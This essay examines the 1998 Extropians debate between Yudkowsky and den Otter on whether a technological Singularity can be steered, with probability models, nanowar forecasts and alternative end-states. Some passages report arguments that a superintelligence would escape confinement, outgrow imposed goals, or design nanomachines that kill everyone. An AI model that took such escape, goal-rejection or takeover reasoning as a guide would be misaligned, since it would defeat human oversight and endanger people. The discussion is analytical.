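# Can humanity steer a technological Singularity, or only choose between it and extinction?

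## The 1998 argument and the ideas behind it

A technological Singularity is the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and the change in the world that follows. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the idea its present form in the 1980s and early 1990s. By 1998 it was a regular subject on the Extropians mailing list, a forum of techno-optimists, many of them libertarians. Most were transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology.

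In September of that year, two members of the list argued over how much anyone could influence such an event. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then working on a design for a self-improving AI and later one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, held that technological civilisation would end either in self-destruction or in a Singularity. He thought that people could at most influence which of the two came, and that trying to control the result was dangerous. His correspondent, identified in the message headers only as den Otter, answered that whoever reached superhuman intelligence first could command the future.

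### Vinge's Singularity

In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) named four routes to greater-than-human intelligence. Computers might become intelligent on their own, or large networks and their users might become intelligent together. A person and a computer might become so closely linked that the pair counted as one superhuman mind. Biologists might also improve the brain itself. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

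Vinge expected the change to be fast because intelligence speeds up problem-solving. Natural selection tests solutions by letting animals live or die, while people can test many in their heads, thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such tests even faster would differ from people as radically as people differ from the lower animals, and they could design still better minds. Vinge drew on the statistician I. J. Good, who pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all intellectual activities would also be better at designing machines. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vinge did not count on that docility, because he thought such a machine would no more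 be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

He also distinguished two kinds of superhuman intelligence. A human-like mind that merely runs faster has what he called weak superhumanity. Strong superhumanity is a difference in kind, which he illustrated with a dog's mind that might never reach a single human insight even if it ran at very high speed. The usual word today is superintelligence, meaning a mind far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field.

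In the abstract to another copy of the paper, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge asked whether people can avoid such progress and, if not, whether they can guide events so as to survive. He answered no to the first question, though he allowed that there would be no Singularity if hardware stopped improving or if the philosophers who doubt machine minds were right. He argued that if a Singularity is possible it will happen, because advances in automation bring such economic and military advantages that any government forbidding them only ensures that someone else gets them first. He did not think locking the machine up would work, since a mind running a million times faster than its keepers would have years of its own time to find a way out. He also distrusted built-in rules, because rules strict enough to work would leave the machine weaker than unrestricted rivals, and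 human competition would favour the rivals.

He left the second question open. He wrote that because people start the process, they have "the freedom to establish initial conditions". Initial conditions here are the goals, design and circumstances with which a superintelligence begins. He compared this to setting off an avalanche with a small nudge, and added that it may not be clear which nudge is the right one. Five years later, Yudkowsky denied that initial conditions matter much.

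### The debate on the Extropians list

Meanwhile, people had started using the word more loosely. In July 1998 a list member named Bryan Moss complained that he had heard several different scenarios called the Singularity, including a point at which population growth becomes infinite. Clemmensen (1998) tried to sort them out for him in *Re: The Singularity*. The economist Robin Hanson wanted a more disciplined discussion. He explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, Vinge responded, and from 6 to 20 September anyone could join an open debate on the Extropians list.

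Fifteen posts from that debate survive in a selection by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). In one, Vinge reduced his idea to two claims: superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and once it exists, further progress will be harder for people to understand than any past advance. Hanson conceded, because on that reading "singularity" meant little more than big changes after superhumans arrive, and did not include Vinge's bolder views on timing and speed. Another participant, Michael Lorrey, proposed that the Singularity is only a horizon that recedes as people grow more intelligent, so nobody ever reaches it. Vinge granted that someone who became superhuman might see it that way, but he kept the word "Singularity" because he expected a change about as large as the one from chimpanzee to human.

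Vinge also ranked his scenarios. The first was an abrupt Singularity arising from widely distributed computing. In the second, programmers never learn to manage the complexity of very large systems, so no Singularity occurs.

Yudkowsky had a more specific mechanism in mind, a "seed AI" that starts out less capable than humans but can redesign itself to become more intelligent. *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998), a response to Hanson's commentators, describes its growth in terms of power, efficiency and intelligence. Power is the computing hardware available, and efficiency is how much intelligence the program gets out of a given amount of power. When the AI becomes more intelligent, it can improve its own code, which raises its efficiency and makes it more intelligent again on the same hardware.

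Whether the AI keeps improving then depends on the size of the returns. If each gain produces another half as large, the total, 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, never exceeds 2, and the AI stalls. If each gain produces another at least as large, growth continues until something else limits it. Yudkowsky called this threshold the Transcend Point. He guessed that the main obstacle would be the AI's understanding of its own architecture, which it would need in order to write new parts rather than only tune the ones it had. Max More, a transhumanist philosopher, had doubted that human-level AI would lead quickly to anything much higher. Yudkowsky conceded that More could be right, since all humans have roughly the same level of intelligence and that level might mark a general bottleneck, but he thought such a pause would last ten years at most.

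He was also confident about the engineering. In a post of 18 September, he said he thought he could build an intelligence with transhuman scientific ability within five years, given computing power equal to a human brain's and the help of a Manhattan Project. He said the Singularity would follow between one hour and one year later.

### Why he feared nanotechnology more

Nanotechnology in these debates meant machines that build things atom by atom, including, in the more alarming versions, weapons and copies of themselves. The engineer Eric Drexler had made the idea famous in the 1980s. Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Singularitarian Principles*, wrote that developing nanotechnology would inevitably lead to a very short, planetwide war. A superweapon destroys its target and perhaps much else, but he argued that a superintelligence can at least have a conscience and can be relied on not to be blindly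 destructive.

Fear of nanotechnology therefore gave Yudkowsky a reason to hurry with AI. By March 1999 he expected nanowar before 2015 and a seed AI only in 2020, according to a message quoted in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* (den Otter, 1999). He did not want governments to ban nanotechnology, because he thought a ban would leave the work to rogue states and terrorists, and regulators would move on to AI next. He acknowledged that he had seen transhumanists make the opposite case, that nanotechnology was the key to the future and AI the exterminator.

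### The thread of September 1998

*Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, which Yudkowsky (1998) posted on 7 September, is closer to a confession of faith than an argument. He had once felt sure that superintelligent beings would be ethical and that he would therefore survive and become one of them. He still expected them to be ethical, but no longer thought this ruled out their "taking us apart for spare atoms". He wrote that he could accept that if humanity died giving birth to something greater. Some generation would eventually have to face the choice between Singularity and extinction, so he saw no point in putting it off. He concluded that people make the future but do not command it.

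About six hours later, den Otter (1998) called this defeatism in *Re: Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*. He wrote that only a handful of people grasped what was coming and that most of them were transhumanists, which gave the group a huge edge. He thought they had a real chance if they watched the relevant technologies and acquired enough wealth to set up a research facility. He argued that they should create superintelligence by "uplifting" humans, gradually augmenting people and uploading their minds into computers, rather than by building AIs.

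Yudkowsky's answer (1998), posted on 8 September under the same heading, contains the core of the dispute. Its case comes down to five claims:

1. Civilisation is dynamically unstable: its own workings, including powerful positive feedbacks, tend to carry it into a different state.
2. Two stable end-states await it, conditions that a civilisation does not leave once it has entered them. One is death in a nuclear or nanotechnological war, and the other is a Singularity.
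3. People can choose between possibilities that already exist, but they cannot add possibilities that were not there before.
4. The course of a Singularity depends far more on external factors than on its initial conditions.
5. Trying to control a Singularity would end in ruin, with the Earth "scoured bare" before any superintelligence came of it, and perhaps with nothing left afterwards.

In the third claim, choosing an outcome means raising the probability of one already possible future relative to others. Commanding an outcome means fixing in advance what the future will contain, including things that would otherwise be impossible. Yudkowsky said he could not command an outcome even with the complete source code of a seed AI in front of him.

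His warning about control concerns what he elsewhere called coercion, in which an AI's makers impose a goal on it and protect that goal from the AI's own reasoning. He thought such a goal could last only if some form of insanity shielded the AI from the truth, and that an insane superintelligence was the thing most likely to devastate the planet. He called such a superintelligence the Blight, after the malign superintelligence in one of Vinge's novels.

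Den Otter argued that "We *can* command the future if we finish the dash for SI [superintelligence]" first. Yudkowsky replied that the Extropians had neither money nor power. He said that enhancing human brains would take at least a decade, and that he could not rely on the world lasting that long. He also said the first enhanced humans would build AIs anyway, since designing a new mind is easier than untangling an evolved one. He trusted humans even less than he trusted AIs.

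The reply that den Otter (1998) sent on 9 September shows where the two men disagreed. He accepted that anyone who starts a Singularity with an AI has "effectively handed over control". But he argued that a person who enhances himself keeps "a fighting chance", though no guarantee, because he becomes the superintelligence. To judge the danger of waiting, he wanted to compare the chance of a worldwide disaster during the extra months or years the human route would take with the chance that an AI would kill everyone. The possibility of moving into space, which he thought feasible within a decade or two, tipped the balance towards waiting. People could then watch one another closely until the technology was ready, and all would upload and augment themselves at the same time.

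Yudkowsky rejected that timetable. On 10 September, Yudkowsky (1998) told another list member, Joe Jenkins, that uploading needs nanotechnology so advanced that somebody would long since have reduced the Earth to "a boiling puddle of goo". The quarrel went on for years. In March 1999, den Otter (1999) wrote that a rational person would delay the Singularity at almost any cost until he himself could transcend. A still later exchange, *Re: Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, includes the reply that simultaneous uploading is physically implausible, so the human route could benefit at most one person, and a member of a group of a thousand would have at most a 0.1% chance of benefiting.

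### How the claims depend on one another

The claims about instability and the two end-states are mainly empirical. Evidence about weapons, wars and institutions is relevant to them, but someone must first define a stable state. The claim that people choose among possibilities but never add to them is mostly conceptual, because it depends on what it means for a possibility to exist already. The claim about external factors is a prediction about minds that nobody had built. It also relies on a philosophical premise, which Yudkowsky stated in *Singularity Analysis*, that questions of morality are questions of truth. On this view, a mind that kept improving would find the answers and drop any goals that conflicted with them. The prediction of ruin is empirical too, but how bad the ruin would be is a question of values. Yudkowsky said that he might find a scoured Earth followed by superintelligence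 acceptable, and doubted that anyone else would. Den Otter wanted to be there himself, and would not have accepted even the survival of an uploaded copy as a substitute.

A civilisation could be unstable and still have more than two possible futures. But if war and Singularity are the only stable states, the present world must be unstable. The limit on adding possibilities, if it holds at all, would hold even in a perfectly stable world. Someone who expects neither nuclear war nor nanowar can still accept that external factors will swamp the makers' intentions. The prediction of ruin does rely partly on this last claim, because the disaster Yudkowsky describes results from the damage needed to keep an imposed goal in place. If a goal could last without such damage, that disaster would not follow, though attempts at control might still fail through error or fighting between rivals.

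Yudkowsky later gave up part of the argument. In his April 2001 revision of *The Singularitarian Principles*, he allowed that a "Friendly AI", one designed to be benevolent, might respect the choices of individual humans. But he still wrote that sooner or later someone will create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that people can only choose which comes first.

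## Why an unstable civilisation might have few end-states

Yudkowsky's claim that civilisation is unstable uses a term from physics. A pencil balanced on its point is unstable, because the slightest tilt grows until the pencil falls over. A ball in a shallow hollow halfway down a hillside is metastable. It rolls back after a small push and may stay there for years, but a hard enough push sends it down to the valley floor. The valley floor is an absorbing state, one with no way out, and so are the "stable states" of the 1998 argument.

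A system can have several end-states. Nuclei of potassium-40, a radioactive isotope, can last for billions of years, but each eventually decays into either calcium-40 or argon-40, which are both stable. About 89% become calcium and 11% argon. These proportions are predictable, even though nobody can predict when a particular nucleus will decay or which isotope it will become. Yudkowsky pictured civilisation in roughly this way, with extinction and a Singularity as the end-states.

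Long survival does not show that something is stable. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom mentions speculation that empty space in our part of the cosmos is metastable, so that a particle accelerator experiment could make it collapse into a lower-energy state. The collapse would spread at the speed of light and tear all matter apart. He notes that this seems impossible on the best current theories, but such a universe would have looked stable for billions of years.

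In 1998 Yudkowsky called the world "dynamically unstable", which suggests a pencil balanced on its tip. In *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), he called life as we know it "meta-unstable" and wrote that it ends "either when we blow ourselves up or invent better minds". This is closer to a ball resting in a hollow, because a metastable civilisation can carry on until some crisis or invention dislodges it, while an unstable one would already be leaving its current state. Metastability is easier to defend, and it is enough for the argument that there are two end-states.

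### The argument in steps

Spelled out, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. Technological progress keeps adding ways to destroy everyone, and it also keeps adding ways to build minds better than human ones.
2. Every year brings some chance of extinction and some chance of a Singularity, and neither chance dwindles to nothing.
3. Nobody can reverse either outcome.
4. So the present condition will eventually end, in extinction or in a Singularity.

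A hazard rate is the yearly chance of leaving the present condition for a given end-state. The conclusion also requires that there be no other end-states, such as a permanent world dictatorship.

History supports the first premise. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists the atomic bomb and biological weapons among earlier technical advances, along with penicillin, digital computers and deep learning, the technique behind most current AI. Researchers can also discover dangerous knowledge by accident. Bostrom describes Australian researchers who were trying to design a contraceptive virus to control mice and instead made a form of mousepox that killed all the unvaccinated mice it infected and half of the vaccinated ones. They published the work openly.

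Yudkowsky based the second premise on one of his rules for thinking about the future, which was to assume that at least one person in any large group will take the action you are worried about. He therefore argued that so long as intelligent life survives in the Solar System, "someone will code an AI". He did not think merely staying alive was a solution, because "Sooner or later the odds run out".

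The third premise is obvious for extinction but less so for the rest. In September 1998 Yudkowsky counted death in a nuclear war as one of the stable outcomes. In January 1999 Billy Brown, a list member, objected that existing arsenals could at most set industry back to its level before the Second World War for a couple of decades, after which there would still be a Singularity. By 2000 Yudkowsky largely agreed. He wrote in the *Plan* that a nuclear war would probably not wipe out humanity and would set it back by ten or fifty years, leaving the survivors in much the same situation as before. A nuclear war of that sort is a delay, and the end-state is the destruction of all intelligent life, which requires something worse.

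There is a similar difficulty with the Singularity, which Yudkowsky defines in two ways in the *Plan*. The old definition is the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. The one he wanted his fellow enthusiasts to pursue is the existence of at least one transhuman "with enough power to prevent catastrophe". A Singularity in this stronger sense is a safe end-state more or less by definition. But creating one superhuman mind does not guarantee it, since that mind might be weak, have rivals, or destroy itself. Anyone who uses the old definition to argue that a Singularity is likely, and the stronger one to argue that it is permanent, is making claims about two different things.

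### Why nanoweapons looked harder to contain

Yudkowsky predicted that nanotechnological weapons would destroy a world that nobody tried to steer. In Appendix A.3 of the *Plan*, he begins with Cold War veterans' reported remark that they do not know how the world avoided nuclear war for forty years. He thought the prospect of nanoweapons made the answer clear. Nuclear weapons, in his view, have built-in limitations that make war unlikely, and nanoweapons lack them.

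In a January 1999 message, Yudkowsky named the main differences between nanotechnology and nuclear weapons. He wrote that nanotechnology is far more destructive, takes less visible preparation, is better suited to a first strike and offers larger benefits to whoever uses it. He did not explain the last point, but presumably an attacker with sufficiently precise machines could disarm a rival without ruining what it hoped to capture.

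These differences matter because nuclear deterrence depends on each side expecting the other to survive a first strike with enough weapons to retaliate. If an attacker can destroy the other side's forces in one strike, the threat of retaliation disappears. If a country can also build such weapons in secret, its rivals cannot tell how much time they have, and waiting becomes dangerous for them. Yudkowsky thought that nuclear powers in this position might strike first with the weapons they already had.

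Bostrom set out much the same worry more carefully. Inspectors can look for the rare radioactive isotopes and large, easily identified plants needed to make nuclear weapons, but nanotechnology would need neither. He judged a destructive replicating machine considerably easier to develop than a defence against it. He also reported an argument that nanotechnology would bring both arms-race instability, in which every competitor's dominant incentive is to keep building, and crisis instability, in which it is to strike first. Yudkowsky's favourite source was *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper by Mark Gubrud archived by the Foresight Institute, which promoted nanotechnology. Gubrud expected warning times to shrink and secret, untested arsenals to undermine confidence in retaliation. He thought war would probably come well before technology settled down again. But he also discussed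 international regimes that would combine arms control with verification and collective security, which Yudkowsky did not count on.

In *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading (was IA vs AI)*, Yudkowsky (1999) estimated how soon other technologies would follow the first assembler, a machine that can build things atom by atom. He expected military replicators within three months, spaceships within six, shields against accidental replicators in a year, a working lunar colony in two years, and uploading in four. He expected that shields against military replicators would never be developed. If he was right, den Otter's plan to wait safely in space would fail, because military replicators would arrive more than a year before a working lunar colony.

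Yudkowsky's account of the politics was shakier. He thought the US government would confiscate nanotechnology, then either conquer the world or try to keep the secret. If the secret got out, someone might launch a pre-emptive nuclear strike. He wrote that all this ended "either in a dictatorship or in a nanowar", but his list of end-states left out dictatorship. He also admitted in the *Plan* that he found the descent into chaos hard to visualise and could find no account of the stages nanotechnology would go through or what each would make possible.

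Some other list members were not persuaded. In March 2000 Robert Bradbury asked how anyone in their right mind could start a nanotech war, since the losses would be extreme and the technology would remove most of the old reasons for fighting. Another member asked why the threat of mutual destruction would not prevent such a war, as it had prevented a full-scale nuclear one. Anders Sandberg replied that deterrence works between two or three rational parties who want to survive, but fails when there are many parties, when some are irrational, or when nobody can tell where an attack came from. He worried about a small fanatical group rather than Russia or the United States. Billy Brown thought that fully mature nanotechnology would favour the defence, but doubted that people would survive long enough to develop it.

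Brown's suggestion matters most for the larger argument. If defence eventually wins, the yearly chance of extinction rises for a while and then falls, and a civilisation that survives the dangerous years might no longer need a Singularity to save it. Yudkowsky (2000) told those working to prevent nanowar that the task was "hopeless" in the long run, and that they should try only to postpone it for a couple of years after the invention of nanocomputers, which he wanted to use to build an AI. But he gave no argument for his claim that military shields would never come, so the case for a permanently high hazard was much weaker than the case for a dangerous transition.

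### The arithmetic

Suppose that the yearly chance of extinction is a constant *e* and the yearly chance of a Singularity is a constant *s*. The chance that neither happens in a given year is 1 − *e* − *s*, so the chance that neither happens in *n* years is (1 − *e* − *s*)^*n*.

To find how often the story ends in a Singularity, add up the chances of its happening in the first year, in the second year after a quiet first one, and so on:

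*s* + *s*(1 − *e* − *s*) + *s*(1 − *e* − *s*)² + … = *s*/(*e* + *s*)

The corresponding total for extinction is *e*/(*e* + *s*). The two totals add up to 1, so the chance of staying in between for ever is zero.

If the yearly chance of extinction, *e*, is 0.2% and the yearly chance of a Singularity, *s*, is 1%, the chance that neither has happened after 100 years is 0.988^100, or about 30%. After 500 years it is about 0.25%. In the end, 83% of cases reach a Singularity and 17% end in extinction. These numbers are only illustrative, but 0.2% a year adds up to about 18% over a century, close to the median guess of 19% for human extinction by 2100 among participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk. Nobody can estimate *e* from the historical record, because it contains no human extinctions. A 1% yearly chance of a Singularity is low by the standards of the 1998 debate.

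The next table shows what happens when the two hazards change. In the last two rows they start at 0.2% and 1%.

| Yearly chances | Still in between after 100 years | Eventually a Singularity | Eventually extinct | Never leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 0.2%, *s* = 1% | 30% | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Both halved | 55% | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Only *e* halved | 33% | 91% | 9% | 0% |
| Only *s* halved | 50% | 71% | 29% | 0% |
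| *e* halves every 50 years, *s* stays at 1% | 33% | 92% | 8% | 0% |
| Both halve every 50 years | 52% | 48% | 10% | 42% |

Halving both hazards doubles the average wait, from 83 years to 167, but doesn't change the final odds. Slowing all technology down evenly would therefore give people more time, which is worth a good deal to anyone alive, but it would change the final odds only if they used that time to change the ratio between the hazards. A nuclear war that set industry back several decades would also leave the odds unchanged if the survivors rebuilt and faced the same two hazards again. Yudkowsky feared that such a war would make the odds worse, because he guessed that nanotechnology would recover quickly and that public fear of technology would fall on intelligence enhancement instead.

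The rows in which only one hazard changes show why he was in a hurry. Halving the chance of a Singularity while leaving the chance of extinction alone raises the share of cases that end in extinction from 17% to 29%. Doubling *s* has the same effect on the final odds as halving *e*. In the *Plan* he therefore treats the shift in probability between outcomes as the important quantity, and says that moving the balance from destruction towards better minds must take priority over arguments about what kind of Singularity to have. His advice in March 2000 to postpone nanowar and speed up the computers fits this too, since both would change one hazard relative to the other.

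But the model counts every Singularity as the same outcome. If rushing to a Singularity makes it more likely to kill everyone, part of the 83% should be counted as extinction, and raising *s* may do harm. Yudkowsky accepted this classification in 2000 because he thought the alternative to a Singularity was the end of all life.

The conclusion fails in the bottom row, where the total hazard halves every 50 years and about 42% of cases never leave the middle. Leaving is certain only if the yearly chances of it add up to infinity. Here they start at 1.2% and add up to about 0.87 over all future time, so the chance of never leaving is roughly e^−0.87, where e is about 2.718.

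That requirement is slightly weaker than the second premise. Even if the hazard shrinks towards zero, every civilisation will eventually reach an end-state, provided the hazard shrinks slowly enough. Suppose the total falls to half its starting value after 50 years, a third after 100, a quarter after 150 and so on. These chances add up without limit, so no civilisation stays in between for ever, but about 4% are still there after 10,000 years. An argument for an eventual end-state on that timescale is of little use for deciding what to do this century.

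A civilisation can stay where it is only if both hazards fall. If people learn to control their weapons but keep improving AI, the next-to-last row applies and nearly every civilisation ends in a Singularity. If they stop AI but not the weapons, every civilisation eventually goes extinct. Someone who thinks steady and halving hazards are equally likely should put the chance of never leaving at about 21%.

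### Will the danger pass?

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that humanity is living through a relatively short period of uniquely high and unsustainable risk. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, at one in six. This estimate is broader than *e* because it includes catastrophes short of extinction and disasters caused by AI. It applies only to the years up to 2100 and is not a constant rate per century.

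Ord gave humanity about an even chance of never suffering such a catastrophe. Together, his two figures imply that if humanity reaches 2100 without one, it has about a 60% chance of avoiding one forever after. If the risk were one in six every century, humanity would have less than a 60% chance of lasting even three centuries. So his overall optimism depends on the risk falling a long way, and fairly soon.

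The astronomer Carl Sagan described the idea before Ord. He imagined that civilisations on many worlds learn to make world-altering devices, and that some limit what people may do and pass safely through a "time of perils" while others perish. In *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad (2023) uses Sagan's phrase for the hypothesis that existential risk will stay high for several centuries and then drop to a low level. He argues that this hypothesis is not well supported.

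Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues against the view that reducing existential risk is astronomically more valuable than, say, relieving poverty. He was not writing about the Singularity, but his simplest model is the one in the previous section with a single exit and with centuries in place of years. Each century of human existence has value *v* and carries the same risk *r* of extinction, so the expected value of the future is *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth only four centuries like this one, while at 0.1% it is worth almost a thousand.

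He shows from this that if people cut the risk in their own century by some fraction *f*, the benefit is *fv*, whatever the level of risk. When the risk is higher, the cut prevents more disasters, but the people it saves will probably not last as long afterwards, and the two effects cancel exactly. The benefit is still modest if people today can lower the risk in every century at once. If the risk is 20% per century, cutting it by a tenth in all centuries is worth only five-ninths of the value of the present century.

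By Thorstad's formula, the future is worth four centuries if risk stays at 20% per century. If there is a time of perils, with risk at 20% for three centuries and 0.1% forever after, the future is worth about 513 centuries. If the perilous period lasts twenty centuries, the figure drops to about 15. People who believe both that the risk is high and that reducing it has astronomical value must therefore also assume that it will soon fall very low. Thorstad objects that they have relied heavily on this empirical claim without enough evidence.

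Thorstad's criticism gives Yudkowsky only limited help. The instability argument requires a hazard that never falls, whereas Thorstad says there is too little support for a future fall in risk, which does not show that the risk will persist. He is also arguing from the pessimists' assumptions, and does not himself assert that the risk is 20% a century. A reader commenting on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, a forum version of the argument, welcomed the model because it let critics object to a particular constant and say why it should vary. The disagreement should be about whether *r* will change, and why. An inspection regime, a vaccine that works against many viruses, or a defensive weapon would each be a reason to let *r* fall, while a new and cheaper way of killing people would be a reason to let it rise. Bostrom thought it would be foolish to be confident that people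 had already imagined all the significant risks.

Yudkowsky also believed in a time of perils. He thought the danger would pass only when some mind became powerful enough to prevent catastrophe, whereas Sagan's successful civilisations survive by restraining themselves. The two could agree about the present level of danger and still disagree about whether beings of roughly human intelligence can reduce it and keep it low. Lower extinction risk alone would not keep those beings human, because they would have to limit the making of better minds as well as weapons.

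No one has good evidence about future centuries. Ord has some reasons to hope that risk will fall, and there are, if anything, fewer reasons to assume that hazards will persist for ever. The present condition seems dangerous and may well be temporary. The stronger claim, that it must be temporary, follows from the arithmetic only if we assume that the hazards persist.

### The nanotechnology that did not arrive

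The *Plan* contains dated forecasts, which makes part of the argument testable. Yudkowsky gave each technology a "Current Rate No Singularity" (CRNS) time, the date on which it would arrive if progress continued at its current pace and none of the other technologies on his list came first. He first gave nanotechnology a 95% chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020 and a 65% chance between 2007 and 2015, with even odds by 2012. He then moved the midpoint to 2010 or earlier because of recent breakthroughs and announcements of large investments. He put AI at 2020 and uploading at 2040.

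The whole timetable followed from that ordering. AI was ten years behind nanotechnology, so someone had to speed it up, and he set a target of 2010 for a seed AI, or preferably 2005. Uploading was thirty years behind and much harder to speed up, so he dismissed it as a way to win the race. Some list members disagreed with the dates. In October 2000 Eugene Leitl wrote that people were in the happy position of discussing crisis management several decades before the technologies that could end the world.

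Leitl was closer to being right. No one has built a general-purpose assembler, let alone the weapons that were supposed to follow within three months. Yudkowsky's 95% range ran from 2002 to the end of 2020. His midpoint was wrong and his range was far too narrow. The reason he gave for preferring almost any Singularity to delay was also wrong, at least for those years.

How much difference this makes depends on the risk of waiting, which den Otter had wanted to compare with the danger of AI. If the chance of extinction is 0.2% a year, the risk over ten years is about 2%. If it is 10% a year, which someone expecting nanowar soon after 2010 might reasonably have assumed, the risk over ten years is 65%. At the higher rate, a builder of AI could justify enormous risks in the design. At the lower rate, spending a decade making the AI safer is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of disaster by more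 than two percentage points. Den Otter had the stronger argument on this point, although his own plan also relied on optimistic dates for settling in space.

The failed forecast does much less to weaken the general claim that civilisation is metastable. That claim doesn't depend on a particular date or weapon, and it would hold as well for an engineered virus as for a nanomachine. With the illustrative total of 1.2% a year, the chance that neither extinction nor a Singularity would occur in the 26 years from 2000 to 2026 was about 73%, so we should expect to have seen neither. Survival is also hard to interpret as evidence, because nobody would be around to record an extinction. The absence of assemblers doesn't have this problem, since people could easily have lived to see the first one.

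The forecast also did not test Yudkowsky's account of how nations would behave once they had nanoweapons, because no nation acquired them. His general rule was that technologies with military potential are "*always* used". The United States used nuclear weapons in 1945, but no country has used them in war in the eighty years since. If the rule is consistent with that history, it is too weak to support a prediction that the planet would be destroyed.

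A further change affects the structure of the argument more than its dates. In 2000 Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology would end the world if AI did not arrive in time to save it. In his later essay *AGI Ruin*, the AI comes first and designs the nanomachines that kill everyone. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, examines whether such machines are feasible, with help from Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, on experiments in building molecules by mechanical manipulation. If an AI is the most likely inventor of a superweapon, then *e* and *s* are no longer separate hazards competing to come first. Work that raises the chance of a Singularity then also raises the chance of extinction, and the original model's reason for hurrying no longer holds.

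## Outcomes that the two-way choice leaves out

Even if the present condition cannot last, extinction and a Singularity may not be the only lasting outcomes for civilisation. A world dictatorship might survive indefinitely, or people might permanently stop developing new technology. To judge whether any such state would last, we need to know what would sustain it and what could end it. Yudkowsky himself had considered several such states.

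### The exceptions Yudkowsky allowed

Yudkowsky's *Singularity Analysis* lists sixteen ways for human and superhuman minds to exist in the same world, or for the present world to survive unchanged. Many came from science fiction, and he roughly rated each one's plausibility. Some would take effect only after superintelligence arrives, while others would prevent or delay it.

In the outcome Yudkowsky called the Pause, somebody develops powerful nanotechnology so far ahead of everyone else that they control the material world. They confiscate nearly all other advanced technology and declare a thousand-year holiday, during which nobody ages or becomes superhuman. Yudkowsky rated this "very slightly plausible", because he doubted that programming nanomachines would be easy enough to give anyone such power. The holiday is also meant to be temporary, but rulers who could withhold the world's technology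 for a thousand years could presumably continue to withhold it afterward.

Synchronised enhancement got the same rating. In this scenario, everyone becomes more intelligent at the same pace, and even the enhanced minds need at least a thousand subjective years to create a seed AI. This is close to den Otter's plan for everyone to upload together. The arrangement lasts only as long as nobody gets ahead, and Yudkowsky expected cheaters to break it. Even if nobody cheated, it would still be a slow route to a Singularity, because participants would soon be more intelligent than any human today.

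He gave a slightly better rating, "slightly plausible", to a bottleneck in which diminishing returns hold minds a little above the human level. These minds might have enormous memories and think very fast, but their judgement and personalities would be basically human. He expected more hardware or a better design to end the bottleneck within ten years. A permanent upper limit on intelligence would be a third end-state, but he rated it "not plausible", while admitting that nobody had ever seen a transhuman mind.

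These ratings are guesses, and most come with only a sentence or two of argument. His objection to the Pause is especially narrow because it concerns the difficulty of one technology. Someone might gain the same control by conquest, by treaty or with AI.

### Plateaus and posthuman futures

*The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) sorts the possibilities more systematically into extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. Bostrom uses "posthuman condition" to mean a radical change in the basic facts of human life. A world of uploaded minds would qualify because of its population, its inhabitants' life expectancy and their control over what they experience. The change need not alter human nature directly.

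Extinction is permanent, so its cumulative probability can only grow with time. Bostrom allows that a posthuman civilisation, by contrast, could fall back to the human condition, though he thinks the yearly chance of this might decline once it had developed certain critical technologies and settled space. Slow growth could also eventually lead to posthumanity without a Singularity.

A plateau is a level at which development stops for good. Bostrom thinks it implausible that humanity has just reached one. He calculated that if the world economy kept growing as it had over the previous half century, it would be seven times larger by 2050 and almost fifty times larger by 2100. Progress could still level off later, but he is sceptical of the possible reasons. He sees no law of physics that rules out a posthuman condition. If the technical difficulty were only a long series of feasible steps,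 it would delay progress but not stop it. Difficulty would stop progress for good only if every route, whether through biotechnology, nanotechnology or AI, depended on systems so complicated and intolerant of error that nobody could test their parts separately.

The remaining possibility is that people decide to stop the research. A ban would have to overcome the momentum of that research, bind every country and underground group, and last for tens of thousands of years. Bostrom adds that if a government enforced the ban by altering people's motives or watching everyone all the time, it might change human life so much that the result would already count as posthuman.

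These doubts rest on what Bostrom calls the Technological Completion Conjecture, the idea that unless scientific and technological work effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Funding decisions affect the order and timing. The conjecture is a more careful version of Yudkowsky's rule that someone will code an AI, with an explicit exception for a world in which the work stops. It also covers only acquiring a capability, so people might still choose not to use it.

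In *Long-term trajectories of human civilization*, Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) use four categories. Civilisation could stay much as it is, suffer one or more serious catastrophes, undergo a fundamental technological transformation, or expand from Earth into the accessible parts of the cosmos. They conclude that the status quo is unlikely to persist into the distant future, especially given long-term astronomical processes. Yudkowsky would have agreed that it cannot last, but the ageing of the Sun still leaves hundreds of millions of years for other outcomes. The categories are paths rather than end-states, so a civilisation might suffer a catastrophe, recover and then settle other planets.

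### Could civilisation keep collapsing and recovering?

Every collapse in recorded history has been local, and other societies have carried on. But a nuclear war or environmental disaster might bring down civilisation everywhere. Bostrom finds it hard to think of a plausible collapse that humanity survives but can never recover from. The survivors would probably rebuild, and their new civilisation might also collapse.

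For collapse and recovery to repeat for ever, the cause of collapse would have to bring down every advanced civilisation, including those that knew what had happened to their predecessors, without ever killing everyone. Bostrom compares this unusual combination to a carefully calibrated mechanism that keeps civilisation within a narrow range. If each cycle carries a 5% chance of either extinction or a breakthrough to posthumanity, fewer than 8% of such histories are still cycling after fifty cycles. The pattern can last for ever only if that chance shrinks towards zero fast enough, as in the two-hazard model.

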